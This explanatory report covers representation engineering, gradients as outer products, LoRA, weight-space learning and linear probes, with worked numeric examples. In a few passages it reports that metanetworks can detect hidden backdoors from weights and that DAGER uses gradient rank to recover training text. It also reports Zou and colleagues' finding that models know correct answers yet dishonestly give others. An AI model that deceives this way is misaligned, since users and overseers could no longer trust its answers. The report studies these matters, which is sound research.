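# Representation engineering with activations and gradients, and its relation to weight-space learning

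## What are weights, activations and gradients, and how are they connected?

Representation engineering means reading and editing a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to understand or change the network's behaviour. Weight-space learning, a closely related field, trains models on collections of other networks' weights, and some researchers now apply its methods to activations and gradients too.

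Most of the literature uses "representation engineering" in the narrower sense. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe a two-step pipeline that finds out how a model represents a concept such as honesty, then uses that knowledge to steer the model on new inputs. Another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), calls these steps reading and control. The wider sense starts from the fact that training leaves behind more than a finished model. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, list weights, gradients, computational traces and optimisation trajectories, and group them under the recent name "neural artefacts". NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has scheduled a workshop on the idea,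 *Neural Network Artifacts as a New Data Modality*, for 13 December 2026.

### From input to loss

A neural network is a chain of layers. Most layers multiply a vector by a matrix of weights, and between these multiplications the network applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until further training. The intermediate vectors are the activations, and the network computes new ones for every input.

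As an example, we use a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Its first weight matrix, V, has rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), and its second, W, has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). For the input x = (1, 1), the first layer gives Vx = (1, 2). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the hidden activations are a = (1, 2). The second layer gives the output u = Wa = (1, −0.5), which completes the forward pass. Training then compares the output with a target using a loss, a single number that gets smaller as the output gets better. If the target is y = (0.5, 0.5) and the loss is half the squared distance between u and y, then L = ½(0.25 + 1) = 0.625.

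A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, does the same kind of arithmetic on text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix supplies a vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running version of this vector the residual stream, and the name has stuck. The transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is a two-matrix network much like the one above. Both kinds of layer take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, a block turns the stream h into h″ as follows:

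h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, a token's residual stream is the sum of its embedding and everything earlier layers have added. This sum is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues.

Only attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and a second token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. A fourth matrix converts the result back to the width of the stream. In models that generate text, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The MLP processes each token separately. It typically widens the token's vector fourfold before narrowing it again (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024, *Backward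 Lens*).

After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns each token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 1.61 for p = 0.2 and zero for p = 1. Training averages this loss over the positions in the text.

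### The backward pass and the outer product

A gradient contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one sweep from the loss back towards the input. At each layer it produces the backpropagated signal g = dL/du, with one number for each number in the layer's output u. In the small network, g is the output minus the target, (1, −0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −1). Raising the first output would increase the loss at a rate of 0.5, and raising the second would reduce it at a rate of 1.

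From the signal to the weight gradient is a short step. The i-th output of the layer is

u_i = W_i1 a_1 + W_i2 a_2 + …

A small increase ε in the weight W_ij therefore raises u_i by ε a_j and leaves every other output alone. The loss changes by g_i times that amount. So dL/dW_ij = g_i a_j, and the matrix of all these products is the outer product of the two vectors:

dL/dW = g aᵀ

With g = (0.5, −1) and a = (1, 2), the first row is 0.5 times (1, 2), which is (0.5, 1), and the second row is −1 times (1, 2), which is (−1, −2). *ResRL* (2026) contains the same entry-by-entry derivation for the output layer of a language model. Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025), in *GradMetaNet*, carry it through for multilayer perceptrons and then for every weight matrix in a transformer block. It holds there exactly, softmax and normalisation notwithstanding, because each of those matrices multiplies a vector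 before anything non-linear happens to the result. (Katz and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their version of the formula has the two factors in the opposite order.)

To reach the previous layer, backpropagation multiplies the signal by the transposed weights. In the example, Wᵀg = (0, 0.5). ReLU let both hidden numbers through unchanged, so this is also the signal at the output of the first layer. The gradient of V is the outer product of this signal with the input (1, 1), which has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The first row is zero because the first hidden neuron's effects on the two outputs cancel, so adjusting that neuron would gain nothing on this example. Computing each layer's gradient thus requires the activations from the forward pass, and passing the signal further back requires the weights. This is why, as *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning*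 (2024) notes, activations and weights take up most of the memory during backpropagation.

In a language model, the backward pass starts at the vocabulary scores, where the signal is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token. For example, if a three-token vocabulary has predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second token is correct, the signal is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The unembedding matrix then converts the signal to the width of the residual stream. Because each block only adds to the stream in the forward pass, the signal has a direct path back to every earlier block, and further contributions join it along the way. Katz and colleagues suggest thinking of the signal as the hidden state of the backward pass.

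The same weight matrix acts on every token of a text, so its gradient is a sum with one outer product per token:

dL/dW = g_1 a_1ᵀ + g_2 a_2ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ

Each signal in this sum is a derivative of the loss on the whole text, because a token can affect later predictions through attention. If we add another token to the example, with a = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), its outer product has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the sum has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, −2). The summed matrix has rank two, meaning that building it takes at least two outer products.

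Katz and colleagues prove that the rank of a weight matrix's gradient never exceeds the number of tokens. If the loss counts only the prediction after the final token, the gradients of the last block's MLP matrices have rank one, because no later attention layer can carry other tokens' MLP outputs into that prediction. *DAGER* (2024) applies the bound to the query, key and value matrices. When the text has fewer tokens than the matrix has rows, the gradient is not full rank, and an attacker can use this to recover the text exactly.

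### What the two short vectors save

Multiplying out the pair (a, g) gives the one-token gradient matrix exactly. The matrix determines the pair only up to a scale factor, so g = (1, −2) with a = (0.5, 1) gives the same matrix as before. Summing over tokens loses much more information, because many different lists of pairs add up to the same matrix. Finding out what each token contributed therefore requires keeping the pairs.

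A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights, and its gradient has as many entries. The two vectors have 8,192 numbers between them, 2,048 times fewer. At two bytes per number, they take up about 16 kilobytes instead of 34 megabytes. Gelberg and colleagues note that storage then grows linearly with the number of neurons rather than quadratically. But a text needs one pair of vectors per token, so at 2,048 tokens the pairs take up as much space as the full gradient. For longer texts, the summed gradient takes up less space than the pairs, but it loses the detail about individual tokens.

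The factors also make gradients cheap to compare. The usual measure is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Over all the weights, a positive value means that a small training step on one example also lowers the loss on the other. For two outer products this long sum splits into two short ones:

⟨g aᵀ, g′a′ᵀ⟩ = (g · g′)(a · a′)

If g′ = (1, 1) and a′ = (2, 0), their outer product has rows (2, 0) and (2, 0), and its dot product with the matrix above is 1 − 2 = −1. The short way gives the same result, −0.5 × 2 = −1. *AlphaToken* (2026) uses this identity to measure how well the gradient of a training token lines up with those of validation tokens, without building a full gradient matrix. At a given layer, two tokens have similar gradients only if both their activations and their signals match. If the activations are similar but the signals are opposed,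 the gradients are opposed.

### Gradient descent, fine-tuning and LoRA

Gradient descent moves the weights a small step against the gradient, W ← W − η dL/dW, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the matrix W of the small network gets rows (0.95, −0.1) and (0.6, −0.3). If V is unchanged, the output for the same input moves from (1, −0.5) to (0.75, 0), directly opposite to g, and the loss falls from 0.625 to 0.156. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, and most training runs use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient according to that entry's history. The gradient is still a sum of outer products, but Adam's step generally isn't.

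Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, starting from an already trained model and using a smaller set of data. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, so the original matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + ΔW, with a ΔW of the same size as W₀. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, every fine-tuned version would add another 350 gigabytes of storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave W₀ alone and train only a product of two thin matrices beside it:

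u = W₀a + BAa

The matrix A reduces the activation vector to r numbers, where r is small, and B expands these to the width of the output. Hu and colleagues also multiply the added term by a constant. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. For a layer of width 4,096 and r = 8, the two matrices hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W₀. On GPT-3, with r = 4 and only the query and value matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, adding BA to W₀ lets the model run at its original speed. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the same procedure five years later.

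The outer-product rule also applies to these matrices. Up to the constant, B's gradient is g(Aa)ᵀ and A's gradient is (Bᵀg)aᵀ. B starts at zero, so A's gradient is also zero at first, and the first step changes only B.

LoRA's low rank and the low rank of gradients have different causes. A short text gives a low-rank gradient whatever the training method, as Katz and colleagues stress when they compare their result with LoRA. Over thousands of texts, such gradients can add up to a full-rank change, which LoRA excludes by design. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a useful change does not need full rank. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. This supports their hypothesis for the tasks they tried, but a harder task could need more.

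### Three kinds of data

Weights, activations and gradients differ in what they depend on. In the small network, the weights V and W are set before any input arrives. The activations (1, 2) come from the input (1, 1), and most other inputs would give different ones. The gradient also depends on the loss and on the target, which is what somebody chose as the right answer. If the target changes to (1.5, −1.5), the signal becomes (−0.5, 1) and every entry of the gradient changes sign, while the weights and activations stay the same. If the target equals the output, (1, −0.5), there is no mismatch and the gradient is zero.

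| | Weights | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on | training alone | weights and input | weights, input, target and loss |
| Size for one 4,096 × 4,096 layer | 16.8 million numbers, once | 4,096 numbers per token, counting the layer's input | 16.8 million numbers per text, or 8,192 per token as pairs |
| Access needed | the file of weights | a running copy of the model whose intermediate values one can record | the same, plus a target, a loss and a backward pass |

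Weights, activations and gradients also differ in how much data one model supplies. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) remark in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that input features describe data, whereas weights "describe the learners of data". Each trained network is therefore a single data point, and learning anything general from weights takes many networks. But one network produces new activations and gradients for every text it is given. Weights are also awkward to work with because reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weight matrices but not the function it computes.

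Anyone can download the weights of an open model and study them without running it. Recording activations requires a working copy of the model and some code. Gelberg and colleagues give an example in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. It uses hooks, which are small functions that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen layer runs. One hook saves the layer's input during the forward pass, and another saves g during the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation already computes both vectors, so recording them takes no extra computation. A user who can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies has no access to its weights, activations or gradients.

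Anyone with a model's weights can compute its activations for any text, and its gradients for any text, target and loss. But recomputing the gradients from the original training run requires the training data and copies of the model saved during training, because each step's gradients depended on the weights and the batch of data at that step.

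## What is weight-space learning, and how was it extended to activations and gradients?

Every experiment in weight-space learning starts with a collection of trained networks, called a model zoo if it was built for this purpose. According to *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026), a zoo stores each network's weights, training settings and test results.

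In a basic weight-space learning experiment, a researcher might train 1,000 small image classifiers with different learning rates and random starting weights, and measure the accuracy of each on test images. The researcher then trains a second network, often called a metanetwork, on 700 of the classifiers to predict accuracy from the weights alone, and tests it on the other 300. *The Reference Matters* (2026) defines the general task as predicting a_i from θ_i, given pairs (θ_i, a_i), where θ_i holds the weights of the i-th network and a_i is some attribute of it. The attribute can be accuracy, the training data, the optimiser or the presence of a hidden backdoor.

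If this works, one can judge a network without test data, which would help with the many models published with little documentation. Damian Borth, a professor of machine learning at the University of St. Gallen, goes further in the TWIML AI Podcast's *Why Models Are AI’s Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (2026), arguing that existing models are an overlooked source of knowledge for building new ones.

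### The first experiments

Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues at Google in Zurich predicted each network's accuracy from hand-picked statistics of its weights (*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, 2020). Their method is still used as a baseline called StatNN, which computes a few statistics for every layer and passes them to a small predictor.

In the same year, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, tried to recover the training settings instead. They trained 16,000 small convolutional networks, a standard type for images, and saved each one at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 sets of weights. Each network had about 20,000 to 390,000 weights. For 13,000 of the networks, they chose all the settings at random, including the dataset (one of five), the optimiser, the activation function and the number of layers. The other 3,000 shared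 one architecture.

The method for choosing the starting weights left the clearest trace in the trained weights. The dataset left a clearer trace in the convolutional layers than in the deepest ones, and the optimiser's trace was mostly in the convolutional layers' biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Metanetworks could predict much about the training from a short run of consecutive weights taken from a random place in the network. Eilertsen and colleagues consider this a privacy problem because published weights can reveal how someone trained a model.

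In 2021 Konstantin Schürholt, Borth and colleagues replaced the hand-picked statistics with learned ones. They used an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the input into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the input from that vector. According to Borth on the TWIML AI Podcast, they trained the autoencoder on the weights of 600 networks and tested it on 300 others. A linear regression on the short vectors predicted the networks' accuracy better than Unterthiner's features did. For one network with 92% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the prediction was 90%. But all the networks had the same architecture and training data, and they were, in Borth's words, "embarrassingly small", with thousands of weights or perhaps ten thousand.

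By March 2026, the field had enough work for Han and colleagues to divide it into three parts: the structure of weight space, compact representations of weights, and the generation of new weights. They report uses such as searching public repositories for a suitable model and choosing better starting weights for training. They also report that the field has no standard benchmarks, that most methods need large collections of trained models, which exist only for some domains, and that what a metanetwork learns from one architecture often fails to transfer to another.

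### Two sets of weights, one function

Weights are harder to learn from than images or text, mainly because of permutation symmetry, which means that reordering a network's hidden neurons changes the order of its weights but not the function it computes.

The small network from the previous section shows how it works. To swap its two hidden neurons, we swap the rows of V, which produce the neurons' values, and the columns of W, which use them:

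| | Original | Neurons swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of V | (2, −1), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, −1) |
| Rows of W | (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 1), (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Hidden activations for x = (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Output for x = (1, 1) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

The outputs agree for every other input too, even though all eight weights have changed. If we write each network as a list of eight numbers, the distance between the two lists is √14, or about 3.7. The original is only about 2.9 from a network whose weights are all zero, which outputs zero for every input. Eilertsen and colleagues warn about this effect, which can place two networks trained with the same settings further apart than two trained with different settings.

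Averaging fails for the same reason. For x = (1, 1), both networks above output (1, −0.5), but their average outputs (1.5, 0). Averaging two separately trained networks often produces a much worse one. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, point to Git Re-Basin, which reorders the neurons of one network to match the other's. After this alignment, networks on the straight line between the two can work as well as the original two. Finding the best alignment is a hard search problem. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the counts for successive hidden layers multiply.

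Transformers have this symmetry in several places. We can reorder the neurons inside an MLP, as above, and the heads of an attention layer. Within a head, we have to reorder the query and key matrices in the same way, because the head multiplies matching entries of queries and keys. Networks with ReLU also have a scaling symmetry. If we multiply the first row of V by any positive number and divide the first column of W by the same number, the output stays the same.

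### Three responses

The easiest response is augmentation. One can shuffle the neurons of each network in a zoo and give the metanetwork many versions with the same label, just as image researchers flip and rotate training pictures so that a classifier learns to ignore orientation. Borth's group used this method in 2021 to train their encoder to give two shuffled versions of a network similar vectors and different networks dissimilar ones. But a training set can include just a tiny fraction of the possible neuron orders, so the metanetwork learns the symmetry only approximately.

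Another response is to build the symmetry into the metanetwork. A metanetwork is invariant if reordering the input network's neurons leaves its output unchanged, as it should when predicting accuracy. It is equivariant if reordering the neurons reorders its output in the same way. Editing needs equivariance because the output is a set of weights, and each new weight must go to the right neuron.

A simple equivariant layer adds to every entry of a weight matrix the mean of its column. The columns of W have means 0.75 and −0.25, so the layer turns W into a matrix with rows (1.75, −0.25) and (1.25, −0.75). If we swap the columns before applying the layer, we get rows (−0.25, 1.75) and (−0.75, 1.25), the same result with its columns swapped. The mean of all four entries is 0.5 in both cases, so averaging the entries of the equivariant result makes it invariant. Useful layers also include row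 means and the mean of the whole matrix, and they multiply each term by a number learned in training. The rule must be the same for all neurons, because otherwise their order would matter.

In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, including Haggai Maron, derived every linear layer with this property for multilayer perceptrons. Maron's later work extended the idea to gradients and activations. Other researchers turn the network into a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight, and apply a graph neural network, which updates each node from its neighbours by one shared rule, so the numbering of the nodes makes no difference. Graphs can also represent networks of different shapes, so one metanetwork can handle several architectures.

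The last response avoids the weights altogether and judges a network by its outputs on chosen inputs. The two versions of our small network both turn (1, 1) into (1, −0.5), so a metanetwork that is given only outputs cannot tell them apart, and doesn't need to. Researchers can choose the inputs by hand or learn them together with the metanetwork, so that the answers are as informative as possible. The method works for any architecture and even for models whose weights are secret. But it can miss behaviour that none of the chosen inputs brings out. (Papers in this field call the inputs "probes". In representation engineering, and in the rest of this report, a probe is a small classifier trained on activations.)

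### What the added structure gains

Networks with built-in symmetry can need a lot of memory. The graph of a vision transformer with about 21 million weights has about 47,000 nodes and 19.8 million edges, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found that a graph network with more than one layer did not fit on a GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory. They instead apply one graph-network layer to the full graph, then merge each layer of the vision transformer into a single node, which leaves 88 nodes and 123 edges for the remaining computation.

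They compared this hierarchical design with an ordinary graph network and with the statistics from 2020. The first four rows below use Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the metanetwork ranks the networks in the correct order and about 0 if it ranks them at random. The last row uses AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Layer statistics | Graph network | Hierarchical, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
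| Accuracy of ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| The same, with a tenth of the training networks | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.860 |
| Accuracy of 21-million-weight vision transformers | 0.877 | 0.804 | 0.940 |
| Robustness of ResNet-18s to corrupted images, with a tenth of the training networks | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.839 |
| Detecting the "Blended" backdoor in ResNet-18s | 0.999 | 0.454 | 1.000 |

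The hierarchical design does best when networks are large or examples are few, as is usually the case outside collections of networks trained for research. Its scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several versions. The simple statistics also do well, scoring higher than the ordinary graph network on three of the five tasks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suspect that simple features overfit less when there are few networks to learn from. SANE, an autoencoder from Borth's group without built-in symmetry, scored only 0.633 on the first task, but it had about a fifth as many training examples as in its original test.

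*Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) also found that a language model did no better than a one-line statistic at finding a flaw in a network from its weights. The researchers trained a small network with 51 inputs, one of which revealed the answer during training but was pure noise afterwards. The language model received only the weights and had to find and disable that input. The researchers found no case where a model extracted information from trained weights that a simple statistic had missed. This was one small experiment, and it tested a general language model rather than a purpose-built metanetwork. Still, any claim that a metanetwork has found hidden information in weights should include a comparison with a simple statistic.

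Network size remains the main limit. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues count only one earlier symmetry-aware metanetwork that handled networks with more than tens of thousands of weights. Its developers trained it on models of up to 1.6 million weights and tested it on one of 111 million, using a 5% sample of the graph's edges. The new zoos include models of up to 86 million weights, but the experiment with transformers of varying size stopped at about 48 million because the ordinary graph network needed too much computing power. Networks with billions of weights, like today's language models, are still too large for these methods.

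### Generating weights

An autoencoder's decoder turns a short vector into weights, so it can produce networks that nobody has trained. This approach rests on the hypothesis, stated in the abstract of an invited talk in ICML's *Weight Space Learning*, that trained networks occupy a low-dimensional part of weight space. If so, a decoder needs to learn only that part. *WeightCLIP* (2026) adds information about training datasets to the short vectors, so that a dataset can help find or refine a suitable model.

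Han and colleagues describe two main ways to generate weights. The first is to use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of a target network. Training backpropagates the target network's task loss through the target network into the hypernetwork, so it requires task data but no model zoo. The second is to train a generative model on the distribution of existing trained weights. For example, a diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy weights and can then generate new weights from pure noise.

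At first, the decoder from Borth's group reconstructed weights with very low error, but the resulting networks were useless. The error was averaged over all weights, so the decoder learned to get typical weights right and lost small details that the network's function depended on. Borth compares the results to the blurry pictures of early image generators. Adding a loss on the network's behaviour helped, but generated models still need a few steps of ordinary training to recover. Han and colleagues add that small changes in the instructions to a generator can cause large changes in how the resulting network behaves.

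Early generators also needed many trained networks, and Borth says that someone who needs 1,000 of them to generate the next one has gained very little. His group therefore moved from laboratory zoos to models from Hugging Face, the main public repository, where around 30% of models have no useful documentation. They selected about 2,000 models for quality and split the weights into short sequences, as SANE does, to handle different architectures. In their best-known result, they started from a vision transformer trained on everyday photographs and generated models for satellite images. Borth reports that these matched or beat a current specialist model and took 350 GPU hours, compared with 12,000 for the specialist. The 350 hours don't include the time it took other people to train the public models.

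Wang and colleagues judge that weight generation is most mature for small add-ons such as LoRA matrices. They consider it to be becoming competitive for whole vision models of 10 to 200 million weights, but still an open problem for the largest models and for architectures absent from the generator's training data. Work on language models has begun. For example, *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) generates pretrained language-model weights with flow matching, a method related to diffusion.

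### From weights to artifacts

The field has widened, as the titles of its workshops show. In April 2025, the ICLR conference hosted the Weight Space Learning Workshop, titled *Neural Network Weights as a New Data Modality*, and every topic in its *Call for Papers* concerned weights. But Maron was one of the speakers, and one of the papers was an early version of GradMetaNet, which he and colleagues designed to take gradients as input. The workshop's successor, at NeurIPS in December 2026, shares two of its organisers, Giorgos Bouritsas and Bo Zhao, and replaces "Weights" with "Artifacts" in the title.

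In the July 2026 podcast, Borth described Maron as applying the ideas of weight-space learning to gradients or activation spaces, "doing representation engineering". He added that gradients and activations, like weights, are neural artifacts. He said the question for any of these artifacts is whether one can collect many examples, learn a representation of them, and use it to predict a network's properties or edit its behaviour.

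This was a passing remark in an interview, and "representation engineering" usually has the narrower meaning of reading and steering one model's activations. Gradients may help with that, but they are not the object of study. Borth's sense also covers gradients, and it emphasizes the learning method, which is to train a network on a large collection of artifacts. Both senses include reading and editing, so much of the work fits both. A probe that detects lies in one model's activations is representation engineering in the usual sense, while GradMetaNet fits only Borth's. ACT-ViT, which Maron also worked on, is a network that takes all the activations of one response as its input. It fits the usual sense because its subject is activations, and it fits Borth's because of its learning method.

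Moving from weights to activations was a fairly small step, because researchers who judged networks by their outputs on chosen inputs were already running the networks. Some soon examined internal activations too. *The Reference Matters* describes ProbeX, which applies learned inputs to a single hidden layer. Han and colleagues mention a graph metanetwork that combines weights and activations by adding each neuron's activations on learned inputs to its node.

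Using activations and gradients also eases the shortage of training data for metanetworks. A collection of 8,000 networks, like the ResNet-18 collection of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, requires 8,000 training runs or checkpoints, whereas a single model can produce 8,000 sets of activations from 8,000 texts. However, a metanetwork trained on those activations can only learn about that model, so studying how models differ still requires many models.

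### When the order of neurons matters

Activations and gradients share the symmetry of weights. In our example, swapping the two hidden neurons changes the hidden activations from (1, 2) to (2, 1). With the target (0.5, 0.5), the swap also exchanges the columns of the gradient of W, whose rows change from (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2) to (1, 0.5) and (−2, −1). The backpropagated signal at the hidden layer changes from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0). Because activations and gradients reorder by the same rule as weights, an equivariant design for weights can be adapted to them.

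Whether a researcher needs such a design depends on how many models they study. Suppose a probe reads only the second hidden neuron. On the input (1, 1) it gives 2 for the original network and 1 for the swapped one, although the two networks compute the same function. This isn't a problem if the researcher studies only the original network, because its weights are fixed and the second neuron is the same neuron for every input. Representation engineering normally works with a single fixed network, so a probe or a steering vector can treat activations as an ordinary list of numbers.

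A strictly invariant design would even hurt performance there, because it has to treat (1, 2) and (2, 1) alike. It cannot learn that the second neuron matters and the first doesn't, and a probe is useful because it learns such differences.

When networks are trained independently, however, the second neuron of one doesn't correspond to the second neuron of another, so a probe fitted to one network will usually fail on the other. The residual stream has the same problem. Reordering its entries consistently in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the transformer's output unchanged, so a direction found in one model can't be used in a separately trained one until their coordinates are matched. To learn across such models, we have to use one of the three responses above or align the models first.

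Fine-tuned versions of one base model are easier to compare. They start from the same weights, and fine-tuning usually changes those weights too little to reorder the neurons, so neuron positions still match across versions. ProbeX uses such families, called model trees, and can compare the same layer in every member directly.

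## How is a concept read from a model's activations?

To read a concept from a model's activations, researchers compute a score that should rise and fall with that concept, such as how honest the model is being. The usual score is a dot product between the activation vector and a fixed direction. Adding a threshold turns the score into a linear classifier, called a linear probe.

### The linear representation hypothesis

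A linear probe works if the model represents the concept as a direction in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

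These papers claim different versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. Counterexamples have refuted this. For example, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. The weak version is that some features are directions. It is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

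Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one specific claim at a time. The claim has to name a model, a place in the model, a feature, a set of data and a tolerance ε. It holds if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

average loss(Wh + b, y) ≤ ε

where h is the activation vector and y is the feature's true value. If no linear function gets the error that low, the claim is false.

The result can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for "black disc or white disc" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc or your disc" reached 99%. The test data also matter. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one.

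A feature can also be stored linearly without being easy to read linearly. If a model has more features than dimensions, the features' directions overlap and interfere with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that this interference limits linear readers more than non-linear ones, but the number of linearly readable features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

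### From examples to a direction

The standard procedure starts with two sets of texts that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. To study truth, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements built from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and half of the statements were false.

The next step is to run the model on each text and save the residual stream at one layer and one token. The token has to come late enough for the model to have processed the relevant words. To choose the token, Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement that Toronto is in Canada and a false one that Chicago is. They copied single activation vectors from the true run into the false run and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The copies that mattered came from the city's name, the end of the statement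 and its full stop, and the final position, where the model gives its answer. They took their activations from the full stop, at layer 15.

More often, researchers try several layers and keep the one that works best on validation examples, usually a middle layer. Lee and colleagues point out that theory doesn't explain why middle layers work best, since the mathematical arguments for linear directions cover only the last layer.

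The last step is to find the direction. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two honest texts give (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two dishonest ones give (0, 1) and (1, 1). The means are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the difference in means, (2, 0), is the direction. The midpoint between the means is (1.5, 1), so the threshold is 1.5 on the first coordinate. A new activation of (2.2, 1.4) is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as honest. The score doesn't depend on the second coordinate, so (2.2, 50) would get the same score even though it is far from all four examples.

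Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, without using labels. Our four points vary only in the first coordinate, so PCA gives (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and we need a few labelled examples to tell which sign corresponds to honesty. If the topic of the text moved the second coordinate by 10, PCA on the raw activations would find the topic's direction instead. Subtracting the activations of two texts on the same topic prevents this, because the topic's shift cancels and (2, 11) − (0, 11) is still (2, 0).

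Logistic regression fits a direction w and a constant b so that σ(w · h + b) is close to 1 for honest texts and close to 0 for dishonest ones, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On our four points, it finds the same direction as the other methods.

The methods give different directions when another feature overlaps with the one we want, as Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose honesty adds (2, 0) to the activations, while a formal style adds (1, 1) and an informal style subtracts (1, 1). Honest texts then give (3, 1) and (1, −1), and dishonest texts give (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The difference in means is still (2, 0), the true honesty direction, but the threshold now passes through two of the four points. Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), which classifies better because it gives both honest texts a score of 2 and both dishonest texts a score of 0. But (1, −1) is the honesty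 direction minus the formality direction, so adding it to an activation would also make the style less formal.

### The paper that named the field

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "representation engineering" in *Representation Engineering* and called their approach "top-down". They start from a high-level concept and look for the pattern of activations that goes with it, without trying to explain the underlying mechanism. They contrast this with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from its neurons and the connections between them. They compare their own approach to the school of neuroscience that explains thinking by the activity of whole populations of neurons.

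Their reading procedure, linear artificial tomography (LAT), uses two kinds of prompt. For a concept such as truthfulness, the prompt presents a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". LAT takes the activations at the last token, just before the model would reply. For a behaviour such as honesty, LAT uses two opposite instructions and takes the activations at every token of the response. In both cases, it subtracts the activations in pairs, scales the differences to equal length and applies PCA. The first component is the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

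Zou and colleagues tested the truthfulness vector on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard method takes the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. They also asked the model to rate how truthful each answer was. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The last column gives the range over three small training sets, which contained no labeled TruthfulQA questions.

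| Model | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often know the right answer and dishonestly give another. The middle column makes this less certain. For the largest model, asking for a rating closes about three quarters of the gap, so much of the low score seems to come from judging answers by their probability. The 7B result is harder to explain this way, because there only the activations gave a good answer. (The paper's often-quoted gain of 18.1 points on TruthfulQA came from steering the 13B model, not from reading it.)

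On five ordinary question-answering benchmarks, LAT beat prompting with a few worked examples by 0.8 to 14.1 points, averaged over three model sizes. It used labels only to choose the layer and the sign of the direction.

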